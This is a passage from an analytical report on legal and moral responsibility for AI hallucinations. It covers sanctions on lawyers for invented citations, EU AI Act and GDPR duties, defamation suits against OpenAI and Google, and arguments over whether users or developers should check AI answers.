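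Leniency toward lawyers who quickly admit errors encourages them to correct the record, which limits the harm once an error has reached a judge. But it may also weaken their incentive to check beforehand, since a lawyer who apologises quickly can hope to receive only a warning.

### Have sanctions reduced the errors?

The number of known cases has kept rising. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in the database in 2025, with just over 30 added that May, about one a day. Between 17 May and 10 October 2026, Charlotin's total grew from 1,455 to 2,184, about five a day, though some of the additions are older decisions that he found late.

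AI use in court has also grown fast. Brinsa reports a Stanford study of civil complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If AI use rose at a similar rate elsewhere, the error rate per AI-assisted filing could have stayed the same or fallen while the number of cases involving AI errors grew. However, complaints usually cite fewer cases than briefs, and one county may not be typical. Judges and opponents also look harder for invented cases than they did in 2024, so they probably catch a larger share.

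Individual lawyers provide more direct evidence, and it is discouraging. Wilson apologised to the Mississippi court at a hearing in January 2026. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy case that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and she again admitted that she had not checked the AI's output. Marshall Dennehey's *AI Misuse in Legal Filings Leads to Second Sanction* describes a Pennsylvania lawyer, Rajan, who was sanctioned again for AI misuse after an earlier sanction of $2,500. Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations* reports that the judge was "appalled" and ready to refer him to the disciplinary board if it happened a third time. These two cases show that a sanction, or the near certainty of one, can fail to change a lawyer's behaviour, but not how many other lawyers started checking their citations after reading about someone else's punishment.

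A small fine can cost less than the checking it is meant to encourage. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all costs $2,250, more than Keefe's fine of $1,500. A lawyer who cared only about the fine would save money by not checking, even if certain to be caught.

The other consequences change this calculation. Rothstein-Youakim lists fines of up to $15,000 and one order to pay $55,597 of the other side's legal fees. If a false citation could cost the lawyer $60,000 in total, a full check would be worthwhile at a 4% chance of having to pay. Referral to the bar can threaten a lawyer's whole career. An Oregon court instead set penalties by the error, at $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation or misstated rule. At those rates, Keefe's 46 hallucinations would have cost between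 $23,000 and $46,000. The Florida judges wrote that they may be less gentle in future.

Courts have also tried to make the duty more explicit. Since June 2026, a lawyer who signs a filing in Florida represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Rothstein-Youakim regards this as spelling out what the signature already meant. The requirement may still help, since a lawyer who must vouch for each authority might be more likely to open it than one who signs a general statement about good grounds. In Delaware, the Court of Chancery once ordered a party that had misused AI to certify its use of AI in later filings.

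### Medicine, journalism, consulting and publishing

Other professions also hold people responsible for AI output they adopt, but they seldom require anyone to check every statement. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a reason for doing so, and simply accepting it may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. A doctor could meet this duty to exercise judgment without looking up every study the AI cites.

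Doctors sometimes cannot check an AI transcript against the recording because the recording has been deleted. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that many hospitals transcribed consultations with a tool from Nabla, based on OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes inserts sentences that nobody spoke. Nabla's tool erased the original recordings, which the company said was for data safety. A doctor who reviewed the transcript afterwards could compare it only with memory, and a colleague who read it a year later could not check it. The deployer of such a system decides whether its output can be checked, so it should probably share the duty to check.

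News organisations usually expect somebody to verify facts before publication. In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 books did not exist, although their supposed authors were real. A freelancer had used AI to write the list for a syndication company and had not checked it. Like the local lawyers who signed briefs they had not read, the newspaper put its name to the list without checking it. Its owner said it had assumed that the syndicator would edit the material.

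In consulting, the duty to check AI output comes mainly from the contract and the firm's need to protect its reputation, rather than from a professional rule. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee for a report to the Australian government worth about A$440,000. A University of Sydney researcher who happened to know the subject had found references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment, which the firm and the government department had both missed. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI language model. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. American courts would reject that as an excuse for a false citation, but a client can accept it if the advice still seems sound.

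Scientific publishing has a rule much like the one for lawyers, but enforcement is far weaker. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, holds human authors responsible for everything in a paper, including anything AI produced. It tells them to review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong. But reviewers seldom look up every reference, and unlike an opposing lawyer, they have nothing to gain by finding a false one. The 295 conference papers in which Sakai and colleagues found apparently invented references had all passed review. A journal could borrow the Florida court's method and ask authors to submit the supporting passage for each citation, perhaps only for a random sample of papers if covering all of them would take too long.

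## Legal duties of developers and the force of a disclaimer

A lawyer who files an invented citation is responsible for it, regardless of what the developer disclosed. The developer has separate duties. Some laws require developers to describe a model's limits in advance, while others determine who must pay or correct the record after something goes wrong. In disputes under the second kind of law, a disclaimer can decide the case in the developer's favor or have no effect, depending mostly on who was harmed and what the reader of the output believed.

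### What the EU AI Act makes developers disclose

The EU adopted the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Article 53 covers developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These developers must keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators who ask for it. They must also inform companies that want to build the model into their own products, in enough detail to give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. (Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks.)

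Annex XII lists the minimum information that those companies must receive. It includes the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of parameters, its licence and acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the origin of the training data. It doesn't include accuracy or test results. A developer could therefore argue that a general warning about hallucinations covers the limitations. A regulator could reply that understanding a model's limitations well requires knowing roughly how often it hallucinates. The regulator's reading seems closer to the purpose of Article 53, but a developer reluctant to disclose more could cite the list in its defence.

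The rules are much stricter for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help judges research the law. Under Article 13, the supplier must give deployers instructions that state the level of accuracy they can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For example, the supplier of a recruitment program might have to disclose that the program ranks applicants less accurately when their CVs are in Polish.

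Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, put competent and trained people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 also requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, so lawmakers evidently did not expect a competent person to catch errors without help.

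Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so the high-risk rules can apply to a model in one product but not in another. They don't normally apply to a general chatbot, but a company that adapts one to screen job applicants can itself take on the supplier's duties under Article 25. OpenAI's terms forbid using outputs about a person to make employment or credit decisions. Whatever its reasons for the ban, it helps OpenAI argue that ChatGPT is not meant for high-risk uses.

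Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties applied. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes a delay to 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of system. The EU did not similarly delay the documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models.

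| Duty | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a general-purpose model (Article 53, Annex XII) | Companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Users, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| State accuracy and oversee use, stand-alone high-risk systems (Articles 13 and 26) | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
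| The same, for high-risk systems embedded in products | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |

None of these duties entitles an ordinary chatbot user to an error rate. Someone who uses ChatGPT for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act, and has no right to the Annex XII documents or to a statement of accuracy, and no duty under the Act to check anything. In a judgment on Google's AI Overviews, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, observed that the Act offers people harmed by an output only a complaint to the supervising authority, in addition to whatever remedies other laws provide.

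Article 50 encourages checking in one situation. Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. But the review doesn't have to include looking up every fact, so a newspaper could qualify for the exemption and still publish errors, such as a list of books that don't exist.

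### Accuracy of personal data

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives individuals a more direct claim. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for its purpose. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has relied on this article in two complaints against OpenAI.

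The first complaint, which noyb made to Austria's data protection authority, concerned its founder's birthday. IAPP's *GDPR complaint filed over alleged AI chatbot 'hallucination'* (2024) reports that ChatGPT had given the wrong date. Models often get birthdays wrong. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data. A language model has no single entry to edit, as a database does. The developer can filter certain answers, but the model may still produce the false date in reply to a different question.

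In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely described him as a child murderer with a 21-year prison sentence, alongside correct details about his life. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since made the service more accurate. Search probably helps people with some presence on the web, but when it finds nothing about a private person, the model may have little more information than before.

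ChatGPT shows users a notice that it can make mistakes. In Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, noyb's lawyer Joakim Söderberg argues that such a notice "clearly isn't enough" because the law requires the data itself to be accurate. His argument is persuasive because a warning does not correct false data. OpenAI's best reply may be that accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose of the data, so a false sentence need not be legally inaccurate if the purpose is only to produce plausible text. But that reply is weak when people use ChatGPT to look each other up, and OpenAI itself treats factual questions as a normal use on its help page.

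The GDPR protects only human beings. The publishers in the Munich case were companies, so they had to rely on German law against Google instead.

### Walters v. OpenAI

A false output can harm the user who acts on it or the person it describes. The first major US ruling on defamation by a chatbot concerned output about Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights commentator. A defamation claim usually requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, communication of that statement to somebody else, fault and harm.

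Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes how the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT in 2023 while researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. When he then gave ChatGPT a link to the same document, it responded that it could not open links, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money. Riehl, who already had the complaint and knew the foundation well, established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

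Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 without a trial. The court gave three independent reasons, and OpenAI's warnings mattered to two of them.

The court first considered whether the output had a defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. OpenAI's terms and notices had warned of inaccurate answers, and ChatGPT's replies to Riehl had included warnings that it couldn't read the document and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. As Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* points out, the court also relied on Riehl's experience of ChatGPT's "flat-out fictional responses" and his access to the complaint, so its conclusion did not rest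 on the general disclaimer alone.

The court's second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. A private individual must show at least negligence, which in Georgia means that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have in its place. Walters offered no evidence of what that care would involve. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and nobody contradicted this. The court counted the warnings as part of the care OpenAI took.

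Walters argued that releasing a product known to hallucinate was itself negligent. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. If the court had agreed, developers would have had a strong reason to stop publishing their error rates, since each system card would help prove they knew about the problem.

Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was. He had not shown even negligence, so his claim failed on this ground too.

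The third reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered none. Georgia law sometimes presumes damage when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He couldn't get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. OpenAI would have won on this ground even without the warnings.

*Walters v OpenAI* was a weak claim, so it is a poor guide to stronger ones. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing this type of case. It also criticises measuring care by industry standards, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets them. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the reasoning about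 readers to weaken as people come to trust AI more. A claimant in England might lose on similar facts for a different reason, because English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader did not believe the statement.

### How a warning to one person affects another

Walters took no part in Riehl's exchange with ChatGPT, so he had not agreed to OpenAI's terms through it. Yet warnings to Riehl helped to defeat Walters's claim. A reputation depends on what other people believe, so if a warning persuades every reader to disregard an accusation, the accusation does little damage.

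The argument works only if warnings make readers doubt the output, and experiments suggest that they often don't. If readers responded to accusations as they did to the general-knowledge answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, a warning shown to 1,000 readers would raise the number who reject a subtle falsehood from about 250 to 320, and 680 would still believe it or be unsure. A court's assumption that a reasonable reader would doubt the output would then be true of only a minority of these readers. Riehl doubted it because he had the facts in front of him.

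Quinn Emanuel warns that anyone who republishes an AI's false statement may face a defamation claim, and that the chat record will show what they asked, received and did next. If Riehl had published the accusation, Walters would probably have had a much better case against him than against OpenAI.

### The later suits against Google and Meta

Several people and companies have since sued over statements that reached more readers.

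| Case | False statement | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Starbuck v. Meta | Took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021; denied the Holocaust | Ended in August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state attorney general had sued the company | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| A suit against Google in Illinois | Serving a life sentence for several murders | Motion to dismiss pending in November 2025 |
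| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Sexual assault, a criminal record and other misconduct | Google's motion to dismiss denied in July 2026 |
| Publishers v. Google, Munich | Subscription scams | Injunction in May 2026; Google said it would appeal |

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, brought two of these cases. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says he dropped the one against Meta. But Quinn Emanuel describes a settlement on undisclosed terms, under which Meta reportedly hired him to advise on political bias in its AI. No court ruled on whether Meta was at fault for not correcting the errors after he reported them.

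In his case against Google, Starbuck lists 22 false statements that the company's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Google argued that its warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on the outputs, but the judge, Adams (2026), refused to dismiss the claim in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams said that nothing before the court showed what the warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. The Georgia court had decided the Walters case after both sides gathered evidence, whereas this case had only reached the complaint. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Google can raise its disclaimers again later, but it will need evidence of who saw them.

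Prior notice makes Starbuck's claim stronger than Walters's. He says that he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. Quinn Emanuel note that courts traditionally judge fault at the time of publication, so a later refusal to correct a newspaper article proves little about what its editor knew beforehand. But a chatbot produces a new statement each time someone asks, so a complaint about one answer can show what the company knew before the next. Once someone has told the company about a particular error, a general warning that answers may be wrong is a much weaker defence.

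Because Google was asking for an early dismissal, Starbuck only had to show that his claim was possible. One of his allegations shows how low this standard is. Google's AI told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI only on this point. Adams let the allegation stand because it was at least possible that the AI kept such records. It seems more likely that the number is another fabrication. Starbuck will also have to prove that particular people at Google acted with actual malice.

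Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google may be a better test of how the law treats harm to third parties. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 and said they had learned through Google that the company had settled with the attorney general. The state had never sued the company. If the complaint is right, these customers believed the statement and acted on it, and the links beside the AI Overview made it look better supported than it was. Quinn Emanuel put the documented cancellations at hundreds of thousands of dollars and the claimed damages at $110 million to $210 million, so the company still has a lot to prove. The case has moved slowly, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026 because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court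 (Reason, 2026).

In the Illinois case, Google's AI Overview allegedly said that a public figure had a drug conviction and a life sentence. Google's motion to dismiss was still pending when Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025) reported on the case. In an earlier case against Microsoft, Bing's AI had merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, by joining their biographies with the word "however". A court sent that case to private arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling. Since arbitration normally depends on an agreement, this suggests that a company's terms can sometimes affect a person who complains about what the AI told others.

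In the US, Section 230 also gives websites broad immunity for content that other people provide. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that it does not protect statements an AI generates, while Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck. The argument for immunity is weakest when the model invents something, because no other person provided that content.

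### The Munich ruling on checking the links

The Munich court went much further than any American court has. When someone typed the name of a publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then answered yes, described subscription traps and unexpected bills, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. It had confused the publisher with other companies. Its main cited source, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

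Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. German courts normally treat a search engine as an intermediary, which has to act only when someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court held that the AI overview was Google's own statement, because Google's AI had combined the material in its own words and added claims that were not in any of the linked pages. Google was therefore directly liable, and the publishers did not have to prove fault.

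Google argued that users know they cannot trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court accepted that this might be true but held that someone who publishes a false statement remains liable even if readers could have discovered the truth. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

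The court also reasoned that if Google were treated as a mere intermediary that had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some research to disprove. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the accusation. Google could compare the overview with its sources without contacting anybody, but it had not done so even after the publishers complained.

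By the hearing, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) attributes this to the AI's "black box" character, which means it could generate something similar again at any time. The interim injunction forbids Google to repeat most of the claims and allows fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awards no damages. Google said it would appeal, and Security Management quotes its spokesperson as saying the decision was "not yet final".

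The Georgia and Munich courts decided different legal questions. In Georgia, Walters needed to show that a reasonable reader would take the output as fact and that OpenAI was at fault, and he failed on both. In Munich, the publishers asked the court to make Google stop, which under German law does not require proof of fault. Riehl had also seen several warnings, while the Munich judges found none in the overview. They did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have protected Google, though their comparison with headlines suggests that it would not have helped much.

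Not every AI Overview counts as Google's own statement. Four days later, a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's claim that Google had used its trademarks to promote cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz explains that the text largely repeated the search results and linked each statement to one of them, so users would see it as a search format. This claim concerned trademarks rather than reputation, but the cases suggest that a company faces more legal risk when its AI goes beyond its sources.

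### When the user relied on the answer

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the person harmed was the user. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death in November 2022. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's actual rules, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

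Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims, and won a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

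Like the Munich court, the tribunal in the Air Canada case held that a link to correct information does not excuse a false answer. But it did not decide what effect a clear disclaimer would have. Air Canada referred to its contract terms without producing the relevant part, and the case concerned an ordinary statement to a customer about the company's own prices. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot may not have been a large language model, because it gave the advice in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT.

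A user who sued a developer over a false answer to a general question would find it harder to win. Air Canada sets its own fares, so customers reasonably expect it to know them, whereas OpenAI has no special knowledge of most subjects people ask about. OpenAI also warns users repeatedly, which makes relying on an answer without checking it look less reasonable. Outside Europe, its terms exclude most liability. The disclaimer is therefore probably strongest against the user who accepted it and lost money. A business that puts the same model on its website can't count on the disclaimer to protect it from claims by its customers, who may never have seen the developer's terms.

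### Whether false text is a defective product

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market after that date. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also covers the makers of components, so a developer can be liable when another company builds the developer's model into a product.

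It is unclear whether a false sentence can make such a product defective. The directive's introductory text says that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. That ruling concerned the previous directive, from 1985.

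A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information, just like the horseradish tip. An injured user could reply that the newspaper printed advice somebody had written, while the chatbot generates its own, so an answer with a dangerous dose is a malfunction of the software. The user's argument seems stronger where the software has a specific purpose, such as calculating doses. For a general chatbot that answers a medical question, a court could reasonably side with either party.

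Even if the user wins this argument, the directive covers only some kinds of harm.

| False answer | Harm | Covered if the product is defective? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose of a medicine | Injury | Yes |
| Wrong instructions for a boiler | Damage to a private home | Yes |
| Wrong tax deadline | A €5,000 penalty | No, purely financial |
| Invented criminal record | Damage to reputation | No |

Most of the errors in the cases above caused financial or reputational harm, so the directive would not have helped those claimants. Where it applies, disclaimers are much weaker than in Georgia. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider instructions and warnings, but according to the directive's introductory text, a warning alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts may presume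 a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that one is likely. But they may reduce compensation if the injured person was also careless, so a user who ignored an obvious warning and took a strange dose could receive less.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. People with purely financial losses therefore still depend on contracts and on each country's ordinary law.

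### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for an injured person to sue. In 2023 it asked OpenAI what the company was doing about false and damaging statements its products made about real people. The 2026 inquiries appear to be broader. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also demanded testimony from company executives later that month, according to the Axios article *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Neither description mentions factual errors in ordinary answers, though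 questions about safeguards could extend to them.

The FTC's power over deception applies more to what a company tells customers about its product than to whether each answer is true. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found it was 53% accurate. A developer that published no accuracy figures would avoid that risk. A developer would be more exposed if it advertised its model as reliable for medical questions and said only in its terms that users must verify everything, because fine print does not generally cure a misleading advertisement.

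## Arguments over who should carry the responsibility

The contracts leave most of the checking to users, and the courts disagree about who should pay when an answer is false. People who argue about whether this is fair often mean different things by "responsibility". It can mean a duty to prevent or catch an error, blame for failing to do so, or an obligation to pay for the harm. These can fall on different people, as when an insurer pays for a fire it did not cause.

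Two people can each have a full duty to do the same thing, as when a pilot and a co-pilot must both watch the altitude. Developers therefore still have to be careful even if users should check answers, and strict duties on developers don't excuse users from checking. Payments for a loss are different because they have to add up to a fixed total. If one party pays more of a $10,000 loss, another pays less.

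### The user's choice

One argument for making users do the checking is that they decide what to do with an answer, know how much harm a mistake would do, and can decline to rely on it. On this view, people who freely take a risk for their own benefit should guard against it. Many people who work with AI accept the conclusion. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of software engineering researchers, one respondent compared generative AI to any other tool and wrote that "the responsibilities stay with humans using it".

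The comparison with tools is a weaker argument for holding users responsible than it seems. Someone who climbs a ladder is responsible for standing it on level ground, but the manufacturer is responsible for the rungs, and an invented citation is more like a broken rung than a badly placed ladder. A developer could reply that manufacturers know how to make rungs that hold, while nobody yet knows how to make a general chatbot that answers most questions and never makes mistakes. That reply is fair, but it would be stronger if developers told users how often their chatbots make mistakes.

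The weakest premise is that users take the risk freely. They can hardly consent to a risk whose size they don't know, and developers rarely publish error rates for ordinary use. A defender of the argument can answer that users who don't know how large the risk is should be more cautious and avoid relying on the system. This seems right for serious decisions, provided that the user has somewhere else to turn. But users also have to keep the risk in mind, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that a system that appears to behave rationally can make them less vigilant even when they know that it lacks understanding.

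Consent also covers only the user's own losses. A user who repeats a false accusation like the one against Mark Walters without checking it puts someone else at risk, and that person gains nothing from it. Both the user and the developer then have a stronger duty than they would for a private decision, because the person at risk didn't agree to the terms or accept the answer.

### What the developer controls

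The argument for holding the developer responsible has four premises, which support different duties. The developer controls how the model is trained and how readily the model declines to answer, which supports a duty to prevent errors. It has the test results, which supports a duty to disclose them. It can correct a fault once for everybody, so prevention takes less effort than millions of separate checks. It also profits when people rely on the model, which is a reason to make it pay for some of the harm.

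The third premise is probably the strongest. Suppose 10 million people a year receive an answer with citations, and each spends five minutes confirming that the works exist. At $20 an hour, their time is worth about $16.7 million. If the developer could look up every citation automatically for $2 million a year, leaving the job to users would be wasteful. However, this saves money only if the automatic check is good enough for users to stop doing their own; otherwise it adds $2 million to the total cost.

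But the developer doesn't know which answers are false or what people will do with them. If it had to pay for every error, it might make the model decline to answer much more often, and people with harmless questions would lose useful answers, perhaps a great many if the simulation by Yona and colleagues is a guide.

A supporter of developer responsibility can reply that developers should answer only for errors they could have prevented at a reasonable cost or should have disclosed. This concedes a good deal, since users would remain responsible for many obscure factual errors, but developers would still carry more responsibility than they accept in most current terms of use.

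The premise about profit is weaker, because users benefit too. A lawyer who finishes a brief in half the time may gain more from one answer than the developer does. A better reason for making the developer pay is that it can spread the cost across all its subscribers. If 100 of a million subscribers each lose $5,000 in a year, full compensation would add 50 cents to each subscriber's annual bill. Some subscribers might then check answers less, as people with insurance sometimes take less care. The scheme would therefore probably have to pay less to users who ignored an obvious danger.

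### Nobody can owe a check they cannot perform

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person has no duty to do the impossible. Some users cannot check some answers, so on this principle they have no duty to check them. Pandit and colleagues make the related complaint that the terms of use give consumers responsibilities they "cannot materially fulfil".

Users may be willing to check AI output but unable to do it well, so their willingness doesn't resolve who should be responsible. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output. One student at first accepted a wrong answer about tax law, an unfamiliar subject, and concluded that judging an answer depends on understanding the field. Another counted agreement between different AI responses as verification,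 although models often make the same mistakes.

One objection is that people who cannot check an AI's answer can still choose not to rely on it. Someone who cannot read a contract has no duty to read it, but has a good reason not to sign it. On this view, users have a duty either to check an answer or not to rely on it, and nearly everyone can do one or the other.

The objection is weaker when a person has no affordable expert to ask, because not using the answer can leave them worse off. It is also weaker when a user doesn't know there is anything to worry about. The student with the tax question didn't know this at first, so the duty would have required knowledge the student lacked. The objection still succeeds against a user who knows that the stakes are high and the answer is unchecked, and who could ask a nearby pharmacist.

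The argument from ability also limits developers' responsibility. If no method can find every false answer, they can't have a duty to guarantee that every answer is true. Some harm will then remain that neither developers nor users could reasonably have prevented, and the only open question is who should pay for it.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, will probably widen this gap. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts them with ordinary generative AI, where users control the output by rewording requests and choosing among the results. An agent's actions develop from a long history of interactions, and it may be impossible to separate the user's contribution from the system's.

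### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who applied economics to accident law, popularised the idea of the least-cost avoider. On this view, society should minimise the total of the losses from accidents and the time and money spent preventing them. The duty to take a precaution should therefore fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whether or not that person caused it. This idea concerns who should check, whereas the earlier rule concerns whether a check is worth its cost for a given person.

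According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), economic analyses of AI liability find that developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. Those analyses cover harm from AI in general, though, and factual errors vary a lot. Citations and medical doses each involve some errors that the user is better placed to avoid and some that the developer is, so responsibility can't be divided simply by giving citations to the user and doses to the developer.

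| Error | Cheap precaution | Who can take it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| A cited case does not exist | Look up each citation before showing the answer | Developer or deployer |
| A real case does not contain the cited rule | Read the relevant passage | Lawyer |
| A dose is ten times the normal maximum | Compare it with a standard drug reference | Developer or deployer |
| A normal dose is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease | Consult the patient's records | Doctor or pharmacist |

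A program can easily confirm that a case exists or that a dose is within the normal range. Someone who knows the particular brief or patient has to judge whether the case supports the rule it is cited for, or whether the dose suits the patient. This division of work will change as the technology does. If models become much better at judging whether a case supports a rule, the developer could become the party that can most easily check that too.

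Assigning responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply can also pick the wrong person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a child murderer, could perhaps have limited the damage by asking several chatbots about himself every month and reporting their errors. Even if that were cheaper than anything OpenAI could do, it would be perverse to make the victim responsible for finding false claims about himself. A defender of the cost argument can reply that the party able to act most cheaply should take the precaution, while the party that created the risk should pay for it. This answers the objection, but it relies on a principle of fairness that is independent of cost.

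People can also overlook the harm a precaution causes. A developer can prevent all dosing errors with little effort by making its model refuse every question about medicines, but then people about to combine two drugs would miss correct warnings the model would have given them.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest person working with it can take the blame despite having had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology's reputation. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

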